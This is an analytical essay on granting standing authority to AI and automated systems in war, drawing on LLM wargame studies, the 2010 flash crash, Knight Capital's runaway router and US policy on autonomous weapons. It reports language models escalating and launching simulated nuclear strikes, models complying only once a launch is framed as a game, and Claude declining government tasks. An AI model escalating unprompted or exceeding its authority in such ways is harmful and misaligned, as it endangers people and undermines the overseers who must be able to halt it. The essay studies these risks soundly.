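*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation in which five now-obsolete models controlled fictional countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models' actions took effect within the simulation, so the study loosely tested authority to act, although much of the concern it raised was about advice from models. A policy brief on the work from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI cites a 2021 study which found that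 wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues provided the human comparison that Payne's study lacks. They compared the choices of 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of simulated players run by language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. This is evidence against assuming that a model would act as an officer would in its place. But the models were older than Payne's, and the experts were deciding for themselves rather than using delegated authority.

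Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, suggests another possible reason for late escalation. Three models chose targets in 90 simulated conflicts, and the average number of civilian casualties they were willing to risk, on the study's scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Models may become less restrained as a conflict goes on, whether or not it has a deadline. This cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's behavior, because it remained mostly restrained in its open-ended games, which included some of the longest in Payne's tournament. The possibility is still a reason to test an AI system over the full period of its authority.

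### Language and legal instructions

Models can also change their decisions when the strategic situation stays the same. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent with nuclear weapons and face no retaliation. In each run, the model made one decision, in the last of ten rounds, after a fixed history of the first nine. Touchent ran every combination of model, scenario and language 30 times.

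When the country was already certain to win and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of the English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. Telling the model which language to reason in had a larger effect than changing the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs and human lives, which were not in the prompt.

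GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when it was sure to win without launching. In Japanese, it launched in 97 per cent of the runs in which it was sure to win. This is consistent with its behaviour on the last turns of Payne's experiment, since in both experiments a player could strike without fear of retaliation. But Touchent tested only the final round, so the results cannot show whether GPT-5.2 would have waited if there had been an eleventh round.

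Although Touchent called the models advisers, the experiment counted their recommendations as launches. A president can reject an adviser's recommendation to launch, but a system with standing authority would carry it out. A launch rate also has to be very low to be reassuring. Zero launches in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent, and the three Claude models' combined record of zero in 90 Japanese runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per cent. An adviser that is wrong that often may still be useful, but few governments would let a system with that error rate launch weapons.

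Instructions about law can also strongly affect escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026), eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Across 3,604 games, all eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its normal level.

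This suggests that a grantor could make a system more cautious through the wording of its authority. The same sensitivity is also a weakness, because instructions written in a calm month might restrain the system only until an alarming intelligence report during a crisis made it less cautious. Adl and Williams did not test which would have more influence, and their games were about pressure within an alliance, so the results may not apply to a nuclear confrontation. The games do involve authority more than advice, because each model chose actions for the government it played.

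### People who give authority to machines

The experiment that most closely resembles people granting authority to an AI system predates today's language models. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give these systems and used different settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

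Using the settings as signals, as the players did, gives people a reason to widen a machine's authority that has nothing to do with military need. A commander might raise the level of automation to look determined, much as the automated threats in the survey experiments on British voters were meant to make Russia look committed. The machine can then act on authority that the commander granted mainly as a signal. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation, so a machine might not recognize that an opponent wanted to back down.

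RAND describes its report as exploratory, and a single wargame cannot show how often such escalation would occur. The wargame is better evidence about the people who delegate authority to machines than about the machines themselves, because a result from 2020 cannot show how a current language model would use that authority.

Escalation risk also depends on how a rival reacts. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its national security institutions. This design can isolate how experienced people respond to a rival's AI, including whether uncertainty about it makes them more willing to escalate. The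 games provide no evidence of what an AI system would do with authority, and a rival that uses AI widely may still use it only for advice.

### Whether the models were only playing a role

A sceptic can reply that the models in Payne's study were playing roles, so their choices do not show what they would do with real authority. His prompts described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and cunning. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool", as the role required.

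Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that crisis simulations played by language models provide data about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They think the models' escalation reflects their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their more doubtful private discussions rarely reach the training data.

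Payne responds that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that the same instructions led to very different behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that the script determined everything, but a weaker answer to the possibility that all three models treated the crisis as a contest to be won, which would explain why none of them ever made a concession.

More realistic scenarios seem to produce somewhat different results. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. He gave military doctrine and historical cases to a language model, required it to weigh escalation against restraint, and ran detailed scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. Nuclear first use was usually limited and usually came when a side was about to lose the regional war. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses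 and bargaining. Like Payne's results, his indicate that impending defeat is dangerous, but they give less reason to expect a rush to all-out war.

A model's behaviour while playing a role is still relevant to standing authority. A military AI system would also receive its role, objective and rules in writing, and its decisions in that role would take effect. Panda and Reddie's main objection also matters less here, because the question is how a model, rather than a president, would behave.

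It is uncertain whether a model would behave the same way if it believed the weapons were real. Touchent found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and took part only after the experiment presented the decision as a move in a board game. Whoever grants a system this authority might find such refusals reassuring, but the system could also refuse a legitimate order that its government was counting on. Someone who convinced the system that a real crisis was an exercise might also remove its main source of restraint.

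## Stopping automated trading in 2010 and 2012

Trading firms have long let software spend real money, whereas the language models in crisis games could start only simulated wars. The software buys and sells within set limits without a person approving each order, because prices move too fast for that. Exchanges record these orders to a fraction of a second, and American regulators have published detailed investigations of two occasions when people or machines had to stop the software. In 2010 an exchange halted trading in its main futures contract for five seconds, and prices recovered. In 2012 Knight Capital took 45 minutes to stop its own system and spread the fault while trying to fix it.

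### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling over fears about Greek debt, an American mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reconstructs what happened next. It is a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate American share and futures trading.

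The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it completed the sale in about twenty minutes. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), which reproduces the report's summary, says that the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, using a mix of manual orders and programs that considered price and time.

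High-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly but hold few contracts for long, bought some of the first batch. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they began selling to reduce their holdings. They then traded mostly with one another, and in fourteen seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

This churning raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000 because the same contracts keep changing hands, a program with this instruction raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even though no new buyer has appeared. The program stayed within its authority, but the people who chose its instruction had used volume to measure how much the market could absorb, and volume was a bad measure of that on that afternoon.

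By 2:45:28, buy orders in the E-mini had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, which runs the exchange, said the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

The selling program that regulators held mainly responsible kept running until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the halt. If the halt worked, it did so by giving other traders time to decide that the price was too low.

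The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically after a large price change. During the pause, their staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms returned with worse prices, and many left the market. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers that everyone else relied on. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes.

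### The dispute over causes

The joint report attributes the crash to the large sale in an already nervous market. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2011) studies the same sale using the exchange's records of who traded with whom. Slides on this research conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded that day much as they had on the three days before. This means that programs behaving normally can make a crisis worse when conditions around them change.

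In 2015 the American authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The CFTC alleged that his program had put almost $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the crash. Sarao later admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders, but not that the crash would not have happened without him. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million (CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016)).

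Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined waiting orders as well as completed trades, millisecond by millisecond, and found that his orders were too far from the current price to have much or any relationship with later price movements. They agree with the joint report about the large sale, but concede that nobody can rule out that some program reacted to Sarao's orders. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a third paper called *The Flash Crash*, offer suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned.

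It is also unclear whether the five-second halt caused the recovery. Aldrich and his colleagues found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had begun arriving late at about the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports carried a label marking them as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The label appeared shortly after the halt, so the halt may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Aldrich and his colleagues call this idea preliminary, and it would be unwise to put much weight on it, but the halt's well-known success is still a single case with at least two possible explanations.

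### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault came from a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

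In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. SMARS sent out millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, resulting in four million trades in 154 stocks. After about 45 minutes, Knight had bought roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

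Knight had chances to catch the error. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average rate, Knight passed the limit in about a second. Staff had to remember the limit because the monitoring screen did not display it, and it was not connected to the router.

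Knight's technicians reasonably suspected the new code, since it was what had changed. They tried to fix the problem by removing it from the seven servers where it was working, but orders carrying the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### Reaching every copy

Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have contained the damage even if nobody knew what was wrong, but the technicians looked for the cause while the system went on trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures telling staff how to respond to such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, a technician who disconnected SMARS at 9:35 would have been relying on his own judgement to stop a business that handled at least 1 per cent of American share trading, possibly unnecessarily. He would have had less reason to hesitate if he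 had practised disconnecting it with his managers' approval.

The missed server shows why a stop has to reach every copy. One server running the old version was enough to start the losses and may have caused most of them, and the people in charge believed that all eight were the same. If an order to stop works on each copy 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will stop all eight 92 per cent of the time. With 1,000 copies, even an order that works on each 99.9 per cent of the time will stop them all only 37 per cent of the time.

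These figures are assumed, and a single switch between the servers and the market would avoid much of the problem. It would work even if the faulty software did not respond to commands, but it has to cover every route to the market, and someone has to test it under load. Stopping the orders also did not reverse the trades already made. Knight still owned billions of dollars of shares, and their prices could fall while it sold them.

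Knight had received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's procedures but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Because the exercise led to the loss, the incident is a reason to separate test systems properly from live ones while continuing to run exercises.

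### The rules that followed

In 2010 the market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a large fall, were not triggered because the Dow Jones index had not fallen far enough. Regulators quickly added a five-minute pause for any large company's stock whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, found this pause too blunt in its *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011). One mistaken trade could set off the pause, which did not prevent that trade and kept the stock from trading even if buyers came back at once.

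The committee preferred price bands that would block trades outside a range but allow trading within it. The SEC approved a version of this idea, known as limit up-limit down, on trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. It made a revised set of market-wide circuit breakers permanent in 2022. These rules and an older one on brokers' own controls make up the main American safeguards:

| Rule | Condition | Result |
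|---|---|---|
| Price bands for each stock | The price reaches a band, for most stocks 5 or 10 per cent from its average over the past five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays there for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 per cent from the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | A 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 20 per cent at any time of day | Trading ends for the day |
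| Market access rule | An order breaches a broker's preset limits on capital, price or size, or appears to be a duplicate | The broker's controls must block it before it reaches an exchange |

The market access rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied, but in the review it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not assess what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the rule.

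Exchange halts would have been a poor substitute. In 2012 the single-stock pauses did not operate until 9:45, 15 minutes after the market opened, and a halt based on price misses a faulty program that trades heavily without moving the price far. The SEC's 2014 rule on testing and backup systems covers exchanges and clearing houses but not ordinary brokers like Knight. In 2023 the commission proposed extending the rule to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. European rules are more direct. Since 2018 they have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders on every exchange.

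### Whether traders rush to beat a halt

A trader who expects a trading halt soon has a reason to sell before it happens. If enough traders do this, the price falls faster as it nears the limit, and the expected halt helps cause the fall that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the threshold formula, the coming halt lowers w, the share of the trader's chance to sell that remains after waiting. With equal stakes on both sides, a trader who is 70 per cent sure that prices will keep falling should wait if w is nine-tenths, but sell at once if it is only half.

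On 4 January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5 per cent and closing the market for the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. When trading resumed after the first halt that morning, the second limit was only two percentage points away, and the index reached it within minutes. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how a threshold can lower prices and make them more volatile as the market nears it, which makes the market more likely to hit it.

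Chinese share prices might have fallen nearly as far without the halts. The currency was weakening, and investors expected large shareholders to start selling when a ban on their sales ended that week. The regulator's decision to drop the scheme suggests that it blamed the halts, but does not prove that they caused the fall.

Other evidence is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied shares in Taiwan, which then had daily price limits, and found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, with only weak signs of this near the lower one. Arak and Cook (1997) found no magnet effect in American Treasury bond futures, and if anything a slight tendency for prices to turn back near the limit. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath found that the pauses introduced after 2010 changed traders' behaviour before any pause began. The pauses helped the market find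 a price, but trading afterwards was more volatile.

American shares hit the 7 per cent limit on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The index did not reach the next limit, 13 per cent, on any of those days, although it closed down about 12 per cent on 16 March. If the magnet effect were strong, the index should have reached the second limit at least once. Four days is a small sample, however, and the wider gap between the limits may explain why it did not.

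The effect seems real in some markets and absent in others, and the design of the limit probably matters. A fixed, visible limit gives traders a reason to rush to trade when the price gets close to it. The price bands for single stocks move with the recent average price, so a slow decline does not bring a stock steadily closer to a fixed limit. The 2010 halt followed a half-second plunge, which was too fast for a person to anticipate the halt. Traders can also usually sell again once a halt ends, whereas GPT-5.2 escalated before a game deadline after which it could make no more moves.

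### Where the comparison with war fails

The E-mini halt stopped every buyer and seller at the same moment, so none of the more than 250 firms active in the contract that afternoon had to trust the others to stop. No one can impose such a halt on two rival states. If one government pauses its weapons and the other does not, the pause gives the second side time to attack. The firms that paused on their own in 2010 faced a milder form of this problem, since each had to guess what prices would be when it returned.

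Exchanges can also reverse some of the damage by cancelling trades, whereas a missile strike on a city cannot be undone. After the 2010 crash they cancelled more than 20,000 share trades, but only those made at least 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so a sale at half the earlier price stood. CME cancelled no futures trades (CME Group, 2010). In 2012 the exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the firm bore nearly all of its loss.

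An exchange makes money from trading, so it wants the market to open the next morning. Its members compete, but nearly all of them want that too. A government at war, however, may want to disable its rival's forces permanently, so it may try to jam the signal to pause or exploit the pause.

Market failures have also been frequent and survivable, so regulators could learn from them. They tried one kind of trading pause on a few hundred stocks, found its faults and replaced it within three years. Governments cannot improve nuclear command by trial and error, and they would have poorer evidence. Even with time-stamped records from both the futures and the share markets, researchers still disagreed years later about what had caused the 2010 crash.

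Knight's failure is a better guide to war than the 2010 crash. Knight lost control of software on its own machines, and it could have regained control without the cooperation of a rival or an outside authority. A defence ministry can do the same with its own systems if it knows what each copy is running and has a way to shut them all off. Unlike Knight, it would also have to worry that an enemy might find and use the shutdown mechanism.

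## Rules on delegating force to machines

Governments' main rules on delegating force to machines call for human judgement, human control or appropriate care, but mostly do not specify when a person has to exercise it. An official who approves a weapon's instructions in January may satisfy such a rule even if nobody assesses the situation in which the weapon fires in June. Governments have not agreed on a check on military force comparable to the controls American brokers must have to block faulty orders before they reach an exchange.

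| Rule | Key wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binds the Pentagon, which can amend it |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | A statement of policy in a statute, with no penalty |
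| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A political statement |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Personnel should "exercise appropriate care" in using military AI | Voluntary |

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It therefore accepts standing authority and regulates how the Pentagon grants it. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, said at the time that the directive did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, the news site Breaking Defense reported.

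According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, American officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible term, so the level of human judgement required can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second senior review takes place before the weapon enters service. Both reviews cover a type of weapon and its intended uses, so a commander who later sends the weapon into a crisis for those uses does not need to ask these officials again. The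 deputy secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, which commanders are most likely to claim in a crisis.

The Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match its commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask an operator before continuing, notes Scharre (2023), an analyst at CNAS. This is the directive's closest provision to a limit on standing authority, and the 2012 version had no requirement about area. But the directive sets no maximum period or area, so a commander could intend a weapon to cover a whole sea for six weeks. Scharre also notes that the Pentagon softened the standard for training and procedures, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

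The directive waives the senior review for supervised systems that engage objects, but not people, to defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A Patriot battery guarding an air base is one example. The threshold formula supports firing early in such cases, but the exemption relies on an operator being able to stop the weapon in time, which may be impossible during an attack fast enough to justify the exemption. The exemption also covers only local defence, which does not seem to describe Golden Dome's orbital interceptors.

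The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it places no limit on the operations that presidents have delegated under NSPM-13. Just Security, a law and policy journal, observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in service. The directive requires approval for weapons with both modes, but a commander under pressure could still widen such a weapon's authority with an order.

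CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon. This would bring more software under the directive, including programs that never fire anything but determine what data the next program in the chain receives.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and required a review every year after that. No revised text has surfaced publicly, so outsiders can assess only the 2023 version. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. This is wrong in the usual sense of that phrase, because the directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes those that can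 attack without an operator's approval.

### Nuclear weapons and the Political Declaration

Section 1638, which became law in December 2024, protects positive human action in carrying out a president's decision but does not specify when the president has to decide. This is narrower than the call for a human in the loop that AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) takes it to be. A president could decide in peacetime that American forces should retaliate if sensors detected nuclear explosions and communication with the leadership was lost. If officers then turned the launch keys, people would still have taken positive actions. The section would clearly conflict with a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but perhaps not with the semi-automatic one that former Soviet officers described.

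The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to early-warning systems, where the false alarm of 1983 began. The administration repeated the promise in October 2024, but the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) criticises it for not detailing how nuclear powers would carry it out. As a more concrete rule, the paper proposes separating early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. A false alarm could not then start a launch by itself, though it could still mislead that person.

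Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty, arranged no inspections and did not define "control". Their statement does not rule out giving human commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Arguably, it also does not rule out a leader deciding when a machine should fire and then switching it on, although that reading would defeat the statement's apparent purpose.

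AI Frontiers argues that the two leaders agreed easily because neither would have considered handing the launch decision to AI. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission may order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. This is good evidence about a leader who expects to survive and make the decision himself, but weaker evidence about one who expects to be killed first, which is the situation the Soviet Union built Perimeter for.

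The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, and sixty countries have endorsed it. The first version, published in February 2023, called on states to keep human control over nuclear decisions. The United States left this out of the version it opened for endorsement that November, so the Arms Control Association's statement that the Declaration covers nuclear decisions is true only of the earlier text. The final text asks states to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This matters for revoking a system's authority, but no one inspects whether an endorsing state can do it, or how quickly.

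### Pressure to loosen the limits

Semafor reports that British officials are considering whether humans must choose every target. If they decide against it, they would be dropping a stricter requirement than Britain's published policy contains. Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site. Wider British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". An officer who approves a list of target types before a mission could claim to have provided both, so Britain might let machines choose individual targets without rewriting either phrase. Semafor's short report, which relies on the Financial Times, is thin evidence of what officials intend, and no decision is publicly known.

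The best military argument for letting drones choose their own targets is that a drone that needs a person to do it is useless once an enemy jams the link. The Arms Control Association still recommends binding rules under which an autonomous weapon becomes inactive as soon as it loses radio contact with its controllers. Such a rule would forbid the most dangerous kind of standing authority, which takes effect when nobody can revoke it. But an enemy would also know exactly how to disable the weapon, and a country under attack would be tempted to break the rule.

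Senior officials in Washington are pressing the military to adopt AI faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda from January 2026 with this aim. (The Department of War has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027. Both steps make it likely that commanders will have many more weapons to which they could delegate authority, though neither step by itself gives a weapon more authority.

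Oversight has not kept pace. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but a commander would struggle to withdraw authority from a malfunctioning system if nobody were monitoring it.

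Some senators want to write the existing standard into law before the Pentagon can weaken it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense act for 2027 would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it. Putting the standard in a statute would matter because a defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. But NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like, so it would put the phrase into law without settling when the judgment has to happen.

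### Anthropic and the Department of War

An AI company can also limit how machines use force by refusing to supply its models for some purposes. The US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough to power them. In March, after talks failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts.

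On 25 September, a federal appeals court accepted the Pentagon's argument that a model with built-in restrictions might fail when the military needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The court noted that Claude had already declined tasks for government users, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, welcomed the ruling, saying no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

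In September a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to target an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products. In August a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The company told reporters that it might ask the full appeals court to review the September decision (Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

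The dispute was about the always/never dilemma: the department feared a weapon that would not work when ordered, and Anthropic feared one that would fire when it should not. Both fears are reasonable, and a restriction trained into a model could cause the first failure while preventing the second. The dispute also showed that the government's own rules settle little. "All lawful uses" can include fully autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows them after review. A supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for a public rule, since the department can buy from someone else.

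### Judgement given months in advance

Suppose a navy deploys uncrewed armed patrol boats and authorises them to sink any uncrewed craft that comes within three kilometres of its ships. Lawyers check the rule in January, senior officials approve the boats, and an admiral activates them in March. By June the navy's government is negotiating a ceasefire with a rival, which sends an uncrewed boat to look for a missing pilot. The boat strays inside the limit and a patrol boat sinks it. Everyone involved had exercised judgement and the software had followed its instructions, but nobody had considered whether to sink a rescue boat during ceasefire talks.

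Burak Oktenli argues in a Modern War Institute article that current policy has an "authority gap" because it requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to ensure that anyone exercises it before a weapon acts. If a machine acts before its supervisor can intervene, the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision he never made. The danger can also build up over a series of steps that each look harmless, such as moving closer, switching on a radar and following a ship. Oktenli proposes setting a system's freedom to act according to what it might destroy. An autonomous patrol boat could then track a vessel on its own but would need a person's approval to sink it.

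Defenders of advance authority reply that the people who wrote the three-kilometre rule were exercising judgement. This view fits the official American reading of "appropriate" and long practice in laying minefields, where the crew decides in advance what kind of ship may set off a mine. Michael Santoro relies on the same idea when he argues for deciding before a battle how to balance one kind of error against another.

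Requiring a person to approve the last step does not guarantee that they exercise judgement. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that operators in Gaza spent only seconds checking targets that AI had identified. During the Iran war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military site. Hehir, who argues the Future of Life Institute's case for binding international rules, takes such failures as a reason to demand meaningful human control and not just someone's approval. The failures also support the case for authorising AI systems in advance, since writing a rule carefully before a crisis may involve more thought than approving a strike in a hurry.

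The reply is convincing when the trigger condition captures most of what a sensible person would want to know. A missile's speed and path come close to that for an air defence crew. The reply is much less convincing when the main risk is escalation, because that depends on facts about the two governments as well as the target. The patrol boat's sensors could measure the distance to the rescue craft, but they could not detect that a ceasefire was near or that the rival would see the sinking as a deliberate attempt to wreck the ceasefire. The people who wrote the rule could have added a condition about ceasefires if they had thought of it, but they would still have missed other relevant conditions.

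Advance authority also becomes less reliable with age, because the conditions it was written for can change. If events have a 5 per cent chance each month of making those conditions unsuitable, a six-month-old grant has a 26 per cent chance of being out of date, compared with about 1 per cent for a week-old one. The monthly figure is an assumption, but advance orders do become outdated, as the Furtherance instructions had by 1968. None of the four rules in the table sets a maximum age for advance authority. Frequent renewal would help, as long as officials still read what they signed and the system did not become more likely to act as each expiry date approached.

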